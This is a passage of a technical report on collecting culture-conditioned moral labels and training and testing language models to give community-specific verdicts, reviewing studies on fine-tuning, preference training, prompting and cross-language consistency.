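The bag example shows why the developer shouldn't label an item too early. After ten answers per country, a majority vote would label it "acceptable" in A and "wrong" in B. If 90 more people in each country bring the totals to 14 and 72 "wrong" answers out of 100, the early vote was right, and the rule gives the countries separate labels. But if B's total comes to 50, its label is "disputed", and the early majority was misleading. The developer should also collect severity ratings, as with other accidents.

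Without the exception, the man's beating of his neighbor would get the label "acceptable" in B. Because the neighbor has a right not to be beaten, the dataset treats this case like the husband who hits his wife. It includes a global instruction not to help and records B's votes separately. The floor also covers the poisoned well, but there it agrees with the votes.

### What has to travel with each label

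The table shows what the dataset should keep with B's label for the dog meat.

| Field | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Community | People born and living in B | The model applies B's verdict to users elsewhere |
| Language | B's main language | Nobody can check whether a translation changed the item |
| Perspective | Annotators' own judgment | The model confuses what people think with what they believe their neighbors think |
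| Number of annotators | 88 of 100 said "wrong" | A verdict from six people looks as firm as one from 600 |
| Date | June 2026 | An outdated opinion passes for a current one |

A dataset needs to define precisely which community its labels represent. Bazaid and Zubiaga first recruited by residence alone, and some participants, including one with a different nationality, gave labels that differed markedly from everyone else's. They then required participants' nationality, country of birth and current residence to match. This makes the label more specific, but it also excludes immigrants and people who have moved abroad, so the dataset shouldn't present the result as the opinion of everyone who lives in the country.

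With the date, a later developer can repeat the survey and look for change. Small changes may mean little, since Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators gave a different answer about 7 percent of the time when they saw the same comment again in a later batch.

The format of the datasets in Leonardelli and colleagues' competition is a good starting point. Each item includes its text, language, number of annotators, individual answers, annotator codes, and hard and soft labels. A separate file describes the annotators. The standard fields don't include a date or the perspective from which people answered, so a developer of moral labels would have to add both.

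## Training a model on culture-conditioned labels

A developer whose labels record each annotator's community can train a model with or without that information. A model trained only on items and verdicts estimates p(verdict | item), the probability that a member of the annotator pool would give that verdict. If the community is also an input, the model estimates p(verdict | item, community), the probability for a member of that community.

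### Why a pooled model copies its pool

Let *s*(*c*) be the share of answers to item *x* that come from community *c*, and let *q* be the probability the model gives to verdict *v*.

1. The average penalty, −Σ p(*v* | *x*) log *q*(*v* | *x*), summed over the verdicts, is smallest when *q*(*v* | *x*) = p(*v* | *x*).
2. That probability is p(*v* | *x*) = Σ *s*(*c*) p(*v* | *x*, *c*), summed over the communities.

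The best possible pooled model therefore weights each community's labels by its share of the pool. In the case of the son who refuses his father's choice of wife, nobody in A and 80 percent of people in B say he did wrong. If nine in ten annotators come from A, the model learns a probability of 8 percent for "wrong" (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8). More training won't bring it closer to B's 80 percent, because the developer trained it to predict the pooled labels, and 8 percent of those are "wrong".

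Each community's share of the labels can also vary from item to item. If annotators in B labeled all the items about dowries and annotators in A labeled the rest, the pooled model learns B's verdicts on dowries and A's on everything else. Similarly, if each community labels items in its own language, the model learns that community's verdicts for items in that language. In both cases the model's verdicts depend on community, but through topic or language rather than through an input the developer chose.

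Training applies the same kind of penalty to a conditioned model, but separately for each community, so the model learns 0 percent for A and 80 percent for B. The developer can later combine these two figures with any weights, but can't recover them from a pooled model's 8 percent.

### Ways to tell the model about the community

The simplest method is to put a community tag, such as "Community: B", in front of each item. A single model then trains on everyone's labels and learns how the tag changes the verdict.

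Another method gives each community its own output. Shared layers turn the item into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*), and a final layer for each community turns these into a probability:

p(wrong | *x*, *c*) = σ(*w*(*c*) · *h*(*x*) + *b*(*c*)),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If only *b* differs between communities, the model can be stricter for B on every item, but it can't be stricter about disobedient sons and more lenient about fights over insults. For that, each community also needs its own *w*.

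Developers can also fine-tune a separate version of the model for each community by training an existing model further on that community's data. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Developers can then keep one adapter per community and switch between them. Survey answers can replace moral labels as training data for any of these methods.

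The last option is to name the community in the prompt when someone uses the model, with no training at all.

| Method | Labels needed from each community | What happens with a community that supplied none |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | Some, since communities share one model | The model guesses from what it has read about the name |
| Separate output | Enough to train the final layer | There is no output for it |
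| Separate adapter | Enough to train the adapter | There is no adapter for it |
| Prompt | None | The model guesses, as it does for every community |

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on World Values Survey answers from 55 countries about 19 topics, such as divorce and political violence. They turned each answer into a sentence of the form "A person in [Country] believes [Topic] is [Moral rating]." They then correlated the model's scores with average ratings held out from training.

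| What they kept out | Correlation before | Correlation after | English norms after (0.80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of country and topic | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

The result for new countries is less impressive than it looks, because the correlation covers all topics at once and a model could do well by learning that people nearly everywhere condemn violence more than divorce. But all the fine-tuned models also became better at identifying which topics divide countries most, so they learned more than worldwide averages. The correlation for identifying these topics reached 0.89 for the model tested on random pairs, which had seen every country and every topic in training.

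The last column shows that performance on English norms declined after training. These norms are ratings by English speakers online, mostly of uncontroversial rules such as not killing people. Ramezani and Xu interpret the decline as a trade-off between English norms and everyone else's. Part of it may simply be due to the wording, since every training sentence named a country and the test of English norms named none. A developer could guard against this by including shared labels without a country tag in the training data.

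Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, compared training a separate model for each of nine cultures with training a single model for all of them. They took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, had GPT-4 rephrase them, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each culture's answers, at a cost of about $6 per model. The single model needed a tag to tell the cultures' answers apart, because the questions were the same for all of them. The tests mostly asked whether a text in one of the nine languages was offensive, hateful or abusive. On average, the separate models scored 8.1 percent higher than GPT-3.5, and the single model scored a little over 4 percent higher. Li and colleagues suggest that data from different cultures may interfere with each other in a single model.

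A later test gives reason to doubt that these gains came from learning values. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer models and ten cultures. The method raised the average score of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 23.8 to 27.2, but lowered that of the instruction-trained version from 30.0 to 28.0. Both versions gave fewer invalid answers after training, so the base version's gain may partly come from answering in the right format.

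They also checked whether each culture's own adapter worked best on that culture's texts, by dividing its score by the best score any adapter achieved on them and averaging the results across cultures. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter, the Turkish one, scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. A result of 1 would mean every culture's own adapter was the best one for it. The instruction-trained Llama scored 0.76. Adding NormAd, a collection of social norms with example situations, raised this to 0.89, and two other models improved by 0.02. This modestly supports collecting verdicts on concrete cases instead of relying on surveys. More text didn't always help, since adding Wikipedia articles as well brought Llama back down to 0.76.

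Fine-tuning can also affect knowledge unrelated to culture. On a test of subjects such as mathematics and biology, the basic Llama scored 35 before training, 20 with the Turkish adapter and 49 with the Bengali one. Turkish values can't plausibly explain the lower score, so developers should rerun ordinary tests on every adapter.

### Correcting the model for the people it serves worst

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained on only a few groups. They asked models to answer "How important is God in your life?" on a scale from 1 to 10 as members of 63 groups, defined by country, sex, age and education. Their error measure is the average, over the first nine points of the scale, of the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers at or below each point. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the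 model always answers 10.

Researchers fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on survey answers from the five groups it had served worst, all of them American. The test question was about religion and none of the training questions were, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers. The error for these groups fell by 16.8 percent, and all five improved. But the model got worse for other groups, and the five it now served worst were all made up of older Chinese people. A developer could avoid this by using a separate adapter that is switched on only for Americans, but would need to know which users are American.

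The training target was also each group's most common answer, which can differ from what most of the group said. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education level, 37 percent rated the importance of God at 10. If a training question had answers like these, the model would learn to answer 10 for all such men, although 63 percent chose something else. The full distribution of answers would be a better target.

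### Preference training

Preference training shows a model two answers to the same request and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 such pairs. They then trained separate versions of a Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

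The researchers tested these models on 900 everyday dilemmas and had another language model score the answers on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. They compared the scores with those of each country's middle managers in an older survey. Training reduced the error by 15.7 percent for Japan and 27.7 percent for India, with the other three countries in between. Naming the user's country in the prompt reduced it by only 1.4 to 6.3 percent, which could be due to chance. Even putting the country's nine scores in the prompt didn't reliably help.

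The trained models nevertheless resembled each other far more than the countries do, and kept only about 18 percent of the variation between countries. Training the model to imitate preferred answers, without showing it the rejected ones, kept 30 percent. The error can shrink even if the models don't become more different from each other. Suppose five countries score 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 on some dimension, and the original model scores 3 for all of them. Its average error is 2 points. If training moves all five versions to 4, the average error falls to 1, although the versions are still identical. Some of the improvement may therefore be a shift that all five countries share.

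People in three of the countries also compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. They chose the trained model's answer 72 percent of the time in India, 71 percent in Japan and 58 percent in Brazil. The result in Brazil could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues asked which answer was more typical of values commonly held in the country, so these are perceived-community judgments. A model could do well on them by matching a stereotype that people hold about their own country.

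Other results are weaker. In *ACE-Align* (2026), which compares methods across 14 countries, standard preference training raised the average alignment score only from 81.25 to 81.56. The two projects used different training data and measures, so their figures aren't comparable, but a developer may not see a gain as large as PLURAL's.

### How far a prompt can go

A prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned about a country. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) correlated models' scores for sentences naming a country and a topic with the World Values Survey. Among models scored this way, correlations ranged from −0.41 for a small Qwen model to 0.44 for one of Google's Gemma models. GPT-4o did substantially better, but the researchers had to ask it for ratings directly, so its results aren't strictly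 comparable. They also counted missing survey answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes countries where many people decline to answer look stricter than they are.

More elaborate prompts can help. *Self-Alignment* (2024) puts survey answers from the target country into the prompt as examples. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), software searches for the wording that brings a model's answers closest to a country's survey results. The resulting prompts beat hand-written ones in most but not all settings, and the paper calls for further tests on practical tasks.

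*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) represents each country with four imagined people based on individual survey records. It combines the model's answers for the four people and adjusts them using its earlier decisions for the same country. On a benchmark of moral preferences in 20 countries, this reduced the mismatch with human answers by 10 to 24 percent on six of seven models. A developer who can't collect labels in a country could reasonably use this method, but it can't recover moral judgments that are missing from both the survey and the model.

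### Which community applies

Even a model with accurate verdicts for A and B needs to know which one to use. If *u* stands for the clues about a user, the model's best prediction of that user's community verdict is

p(*v* | *x*, *u*) = Σ p(*c* | *u*) p(*v* | *x*, *c*).

The prediction is again a mixture, now weighted by guesses about the user's community instead of each community's share of the pool. Suppose a user writes from A, where 70 percent of users belong to A's community and 30 percent to B's. The prediction for "wrong" in the son's case is 24 percent (0.3 × 0.8), which describes neither community. If the model always assumes A, it misidentifies the community of three users in ten. It can avoid both problems by asking which community the user belongs to, and it needs to ask only when the communities' verdicts differ. If the father locks his son in a room, A and B agree, so the model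 can give the same answer to every user without asking.

A user's own statement is usually the best clue to which culture's labels apply, but people mention their background for different reasons. A user who writes "I'm from B, and my father has chosen a wife for me" may want B's view, or he may be explaining what he wants to escape. A model also can't learn much from a user's country about their class or religion, which can matter more.

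A model that infers a user's culture from their location will treat migrants and travelers as locals. A son who moved from B to A gets A's verdict, which may not help him predict how his family will react. When he visits his parents in B, he gets the opposite answer to the same question, although his views haven't changed.

Language is probably the weakest of the three clues, because people in several countries often speak the same one. *Self-Alignment* assigns each language to a single country, so Bengali speakers in India and Bangladesh would get the same values. CultureLLM's "Arabic" answers are averages for Jordan and Iraq, and a Moroccan may not agree with them. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment in which a model trained on Japanese norms written in English did better than one trained on Western norms written in Japanese.

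Yao and colleagues screened participants on a combination of attributes because no single attribute could establish cultural affiliation. A chatbot rarely has all this information about its users, and asking for some of it would be intrusive or even dangerous.

Yao and colleagues object to learning each user's own preferences instead of community norms, because this takes a lot of data per person and individual preferences can't settle questions that depend on what other people expect. The son's preferences, for example, don't show whether his uncles will still speak to him.

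Some users belong to two communities, and some disputes involve two. If a son lives in community A and his father in community B, B's verdict helps explain the father's anger, and A's helps predict what the son's friends will say. Averaging the verdicts would lose both pieces of information, so the model should report them separately. Other requests don't specify a community, as when a company sends a model thousands of comments to sort without saying who will read them. Unless the developer has chosen a default, the model's answers will then reflect whatever mixture of communities was in the training data.

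Developers should publish their default, for example in a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. A useful rule would state which clues the model may use and what it should do when those clues are missing or conflict. It would also list the verdicts that no community's label can change, such as those covered by minimum human-rights standards.

### Stereotypes, and describing several views

A conditioned model can be wrong about a whole community. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3, before fine-tuning on surveys, treated wife-beating, political violence and several other acts as more acceptable in non-Western and poorer countries than people there had said in the survey. Its training text may have described those countries mainly when something violent happened, or from an outsider's point of view. GPT-3 is an old model, but any model that has to infer a community's views from its name could make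 a similar mistake. The remedy is to compare the model's answers with those of people who live there.

A model can also represent a community accurately but misjudge an individual user. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model which defaults to the average of a user's country risks stereotyping, while one that ignores national tendencies flattens real differences. They leave open where to draw the line. Where survey respondents believed that men should have more right to jobs than women, the data also include arguments for that view. The trained models changed little on gender equality, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change. A developer who sees this needs to decide whether it is a failure to represent a country or a limit worth keeping.

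Describing several views avoids having to guess which one the user holds. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness in GPT-3.5, which they say tended to discuss a question from several perspectives and call for respect, while their fine-tuned models gave clear opinions. Their criticism is reasonable for classification, where a moderator needs to know whether to remove a comment. It is less convincing for advice, because a clear opinion doesn't help the son if it reflects the wrong community's views.

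An answer can include several views and still be specific. If the training data include people's reasons as well as their verdicts, the model could tell the son that most people surveyed in B think he did wrong, mainly because of what they believe a son owes his father.

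## Testing a model's moral verdicts across cultures

When a model tells the son what most people in B think, it can be wrong even if its average accuracy across countries is high. Before testing for this, the developer has to decide what counts as a correct reply. If the question is "What do most people in B think of the son?", new answers from people in B determine the correct reply, which shouldn't depend on the language of the question or on who asks. If the question is "Did he do wrong?", the correct reply depends on the default the developer has published.

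### New annotators as well as new items

Developers usually test a model on items it hasn't seen. But if the same annotators labeled the training items and the test items, a high score may show only that the model has learned those people's habits. In tests by Orlikowski and colleagues, demographic traits helped Llama 3 8B only with annotators whose labels it had already seen. A smaller check with Mistral 7B gave similar results.

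Even when they tested the model on new annotators, the texts could still appear in the training data with other people's labels. A stricter test uses new annotators and new items together. If a developer sets aside a fifth of each, the ratings divide as follows:

| | Familiar annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar items | 64% (used for training) | 16% |
| New items | 16% | 4% |

The last 4 percent is closest to real use, where the user and the situation are both new. In a dataset the size of D3CODE, it would contain about 5,600 ratings, or 700 for each of the eight regions. That is enough to compare regions but not to judge single items.

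### Errors for each community and the worst-served one

If a model's verdicts are wrong 5 percent of the time for 19 communities and 45 percent of the time for the twentieth, its average error rate is only 7 percent. The developer should therefore report each community's error rate separately.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.3 70B, on how acceptable people in a given country find acts such as divorce. Claude 3 Opus matched the World Values Survey best, with a correlation of 0.90. Across all the models, the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions but 0.61 for the others. Squaring these averages suggests that the models' ratings account for about 67 percent of the variation in Western answers and 37 percent elsewhere.

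A correlation doesn't show whether a model is too strict, because adding the same amount to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged. A developer should also report the average gap between the model's ratings and people's.

The community with the lowest test score will look worse served than it is, because its score is low partly by chance. If a model is right 80 percent of the time for each of 20 communities, and the developer has 200 test answers from each, the lowest score will be around 75 percent. It is safer to identify the worst-served community with half of the test data and measure the model's error for that community with the other half.

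Models may also serve some people within a community badly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, ran 15 prediction algorithms on 46 English datasets in which people rated texts. Most were specialized algorithms that learn from each person's earlier ratings, not chatbots. The more a person disagreed with others, the less accurately the algorithms predicted that person's ratings. Predictions were not significantly worse for people who had given fewer ratings, so collecting more answers from the same dissenters may not help much.

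Some of the annotators who disagree may be careless, and no model can predict careless answers. A developer can check for this by asking annotators to judge a few items twice. If the people in B who side with the son give the same answers again, carelessness probably doesn't explain the model's errors in predicting their answers.

### The spread of answers

Suppose half the annotators in B rate an act 0 and half rate it 4. A model that always answers 2 matches their average, although none of them gave that answer. The Wasserstein distance detects this mismatch because it measures how far answers have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other, which is 2 points here.

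*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) gives a real example, from argument quality rather than morality. It calculates how well perfect predictions for one group of annotators, such as experts, would fit another, such as crowd workers. The two groups' answers were furthest apart in cases where the error in the average was lower. A developer who compared only averages could therefore pick a poor substitute for the missing group.

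Models can also make countries look too similar. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to small and large versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. He told each model to answer from the perspective of one of 19 countries or cultural groups and collected 50 sets of answers for each. Llama 3.1 8B's scores for authority and loyalty differed little between countries, while people's differed much more.

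He concludes that the models flatten moral diversity, but the extent varied widely. The country made a statistically significant difference on 34 of the 36 statements for Qwen 2.5 7B, 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and only 2 for Mistral 7B. Even Qwen's differences could be tiny, because when a model gives nearly the same answer 50 times, a difference of a tenth of a point can be statistically significant.

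The models fit Japan especially badly. Japan's low scores may partly reflect how people there use rating scales, so the models may have missed how they answer surveys as well as their moral views. The size of the errors is hard to interpret because one reported average error for Japan is 4.3 points, and the largest possible gap on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points.

A simpler measure is

retained spread = standard deviation of the model's country averages / standard deviation of people's country averages.

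If three countries average 2, 3 and 4 and the model gives 2.8, 3 and 3.2, the model matches the overall average but retains only 20% of the spread between countries. The developer can calculate the same ratio for individuals within each country.

### The same situation in another language

Li and colleagues describe a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese. To find the cause of such differences, the researchers gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, dilemmas in English and Chinese and had them reason about each version in both languages.

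The language the models reasoned in changed the overall share of harsh verdicts about twice as much as the dilemma's language did, but the effect varied widely between models. Switching the reasoning language moved the share by more than 20 percentage points for Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, and by less than 3 for Claude.

Counting changed verdicts gives a different result from measuring the overall shift. If ten verdicts become harsher and ten become milder, the overall share stays the same, but 20 users get a different answer. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the reasoning language reversed 0.56 to 1.08 times as many verdicts as changing the dilemma's language, depending on the model. By this measure, the dilemma's language mattered at least as much for most models. A developer should report both the overall shift and the share of verdicts that changed.

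The translation probably isn't the main cause, because the twofold difference in overall shifts remained when the team used Google Translate. But the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, so less reasoning may partly explain the more lenient verdicts.

In the latest version of their paper, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on dilemmas and verdicts from China. The models matched the Chinese annotators best in Russian, with a score of only 0.51 out of 1, and English, Chinese and Spanish were close behind. If writing in a language led a model to apply its speakers' norms, the match should have been best in Chinese.

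Farid and colleagues also had another model classify Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in five of the six languages, and duty-based reasoning was in Hindi. So the verdicts changed more with the language than the type of reasoning did.

Developers need a baseline when they compare a model's verdicts before and after translation, because rewording a question in the same language also changes some verdicts. If 8 percent of verdicts change after rewording and 20 percent after translation, the language probably accounts for about 12 of those 20 percentage points.

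### The same question from a different user

*User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested whether a user's profession affects a model's verdicts. In 12,000 conversations, a simulated user with a profession such as judge or debt collector discussed their ordinary work without taking any moral position, then asked how wrong an act seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten acts came from Gert's moral rules, which the Delphi team also used.

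Average ratings of breaking the law differed by 36 points between the harshest and most lenient of the 20 professions in GPT-4.1-mini, and by 22 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These gaps compare extremes, so two typical users would see a smaller difference. Gemini's ratings of killing hardly changed, but they averaged 99.5, which left almost no room for a harsher verdict.

Both models are small and don't reason at length before they answer. The study varied professions instead of nationalities, and it had no conversations without a profession for comparison. Still, a few messages about someone's job changed the ratings, which gives developers a good reason to test whether stated background affects a model's verdicts.

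A developer could adapt the design by having the user say "I grew up in A", "I grew up in B" or nothing about where they grew up, and repeating each conversation 30 times.

| User's question | Should the stated background change the answer? |
|---|---|
| "What do most people in B think of the son?" | No |
| "Did I wrong my father?" | Only as the published default allows |
| "How can I lock my son in his room?" | No, the model should refuse everyone |

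### Whether a human-rights floor holds

Global labels based on human rights need a separate test because they are supposed to hold regardless of language or user instructions. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), Samway, Takagi and colleagues wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, and translated them into seven other languages. Eleven models, including GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 27B, gave free-text responses. GPT-4.1 then scored each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

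Most models endorsed the restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 varied the most, averaging 2.8 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers told the models to defend government authority above all else, Gemma's average approached 5, while Claude's stayed at 2.4.

Software translated the non-English answers before GPT-4.1 scored them, so translation errors may account for some of the differences. The scoring is also imprecise, since two people who checked a sample gave exactly the same score only 56 percent of the time. A score of 3 may be reasonable, because a natural disaster may justify some restrictions. But endorsing a restriction in Hindi and rejecting the same one in Spanish is much harder to justify.

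### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, using 500 short moral cases, that models can reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human annotators' majority verdict 88 to 89 percent of the time. In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll in cash because he stole the car. The annotators and the models all rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators said that the theft was irrelevant to the toll, while the reason in every model's answer was that it was morally wrong.

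In cases about excuses, the annotators most often gave "irrelevant" as their reason (38 percent), while the three commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time.

The researchers also compared which moral principles people and models cited. They measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both cited by the number that either cited. If an annotator cites harm and respect and a model cites harm and justice, the overlap is one third. In everyday cases, the average overlap was 0.35 between annotators and models and 0.42 among annotators. In cases about excuses, the figures were 0.24 and 0.27. Annotators often differed from one another too, so most of the low overlap isn't specific to models. The results for excuses like the driver's are stronger evidence of a difference.

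The five annotators were all from Central Europe, so the study doesn't compare cultures, but the problem it identifies also affects culture-conditioned labels. Suppose annotators in B condemn the son for breaking his promise to accept his father's choice, and a model condemns him for disobeying. Their verdicts match, but if the developer removes the promise from the item, most people in B may side with the son while the model still condemns him.

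Developers can test for this with pairs of items that differ only in the detail annotators gave as their reason. New annotators then judge both items in each pair. This is a better test than asking the model to explain its verdict, because the explanation may not match what produced the verdict.

### How stable the tests are

A test of cultural alignment is of little use if minor changes in its format reverse the result. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 survey questions to five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries' answers.

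The answer options in a test can also create a finding. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking of countries when the model had to choose between them, but when they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time.

They also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A software-optimized prompt reduced this ratio to 1.9, which is still poor, but the improvement suggests that the prompt caused part of the failure.

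*EvalMORAAL* reports correlations of up to 0.90, which are some evidence that models can predict survey averages fairly well, although the paper isn't a direct reply to the criticism. Its results also support part of that criticism. Mohammadi and colleagues scored every model in two ways, by asking for a rating after brief reasoning and by comparing the probabilities of words such as "right" and "wrong". On the World Values Survey, correlations were on average 0.10 higher with ratings than with word probabilities. Samway and colleagues also found that the answer format affected results on 20 scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from four human annotators when choosing a number, but nine did when answering in their own words.

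Khan and colleagues don't consider cultural alignment tests fundamentally invalid. A change in format matters less for comparisons between countries if it affects every country equally. For example, if a new format raises a model's ratings from 0.30 to 0.45 for country A and from 0.60 to 0.75 for country B, the gap is still 0.30. If B's rating falls to 0.45 instead, the gap disappears. The developer should run each test in several formats and report how much both the ratings and the gap between countries vary. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the test plan in advance, so that nobody can choose the most flattering format afterward.

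The results may not carry over to newer models. The most recent commercial models in these studies are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, and the most recent open ones are Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. None of the studies covers the largest companies' current flagship models, so a developer using one of those would have to rerun the tests.

### Finding labels in the wrong category

These tests can also reveal that the developer sorted a label wrongly, but only if the model is scored against answers from new annotators. A model that has learned a mistaken label perfectly will pass any test that uses the same label. The numbers below are invented.

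| Item | Stored label | New annotators who say "wrong" | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man reads his neighbor's letters | A: wrong; B: acceptable | A: 88 of 100; B: 84 of 100 | A shared label wrongly split |
| A manager gives his nephew a job | Global: wrong | A: 85 of 100; B: 22 of 100 | A local label wrongly made global |

For the letters, the developer can confirm the mistake by swapping the community tags. If the model predicts the verdicts of B's new annotators better with A's tag than with B's, the separate label for B is making the model less accurate. With 100 annotators per country, the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, but the majority in each country is clear.

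In the nephew case, the model's answer of "wrong" matches the verdict of 85 percent of people in A but only 22 percent in B, so the errors are concentrated in one community. Before splitting the label, the developer should have people in B rewrite the item in their own language and collect new verdicts on it. If most people in B now say "wrong", the translation probably caused the disagreement. If they still accept the manager's choice, B needs its own label.

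This check doesn't apply to global labels based on a human right, since those don't depend on annotators' votes.
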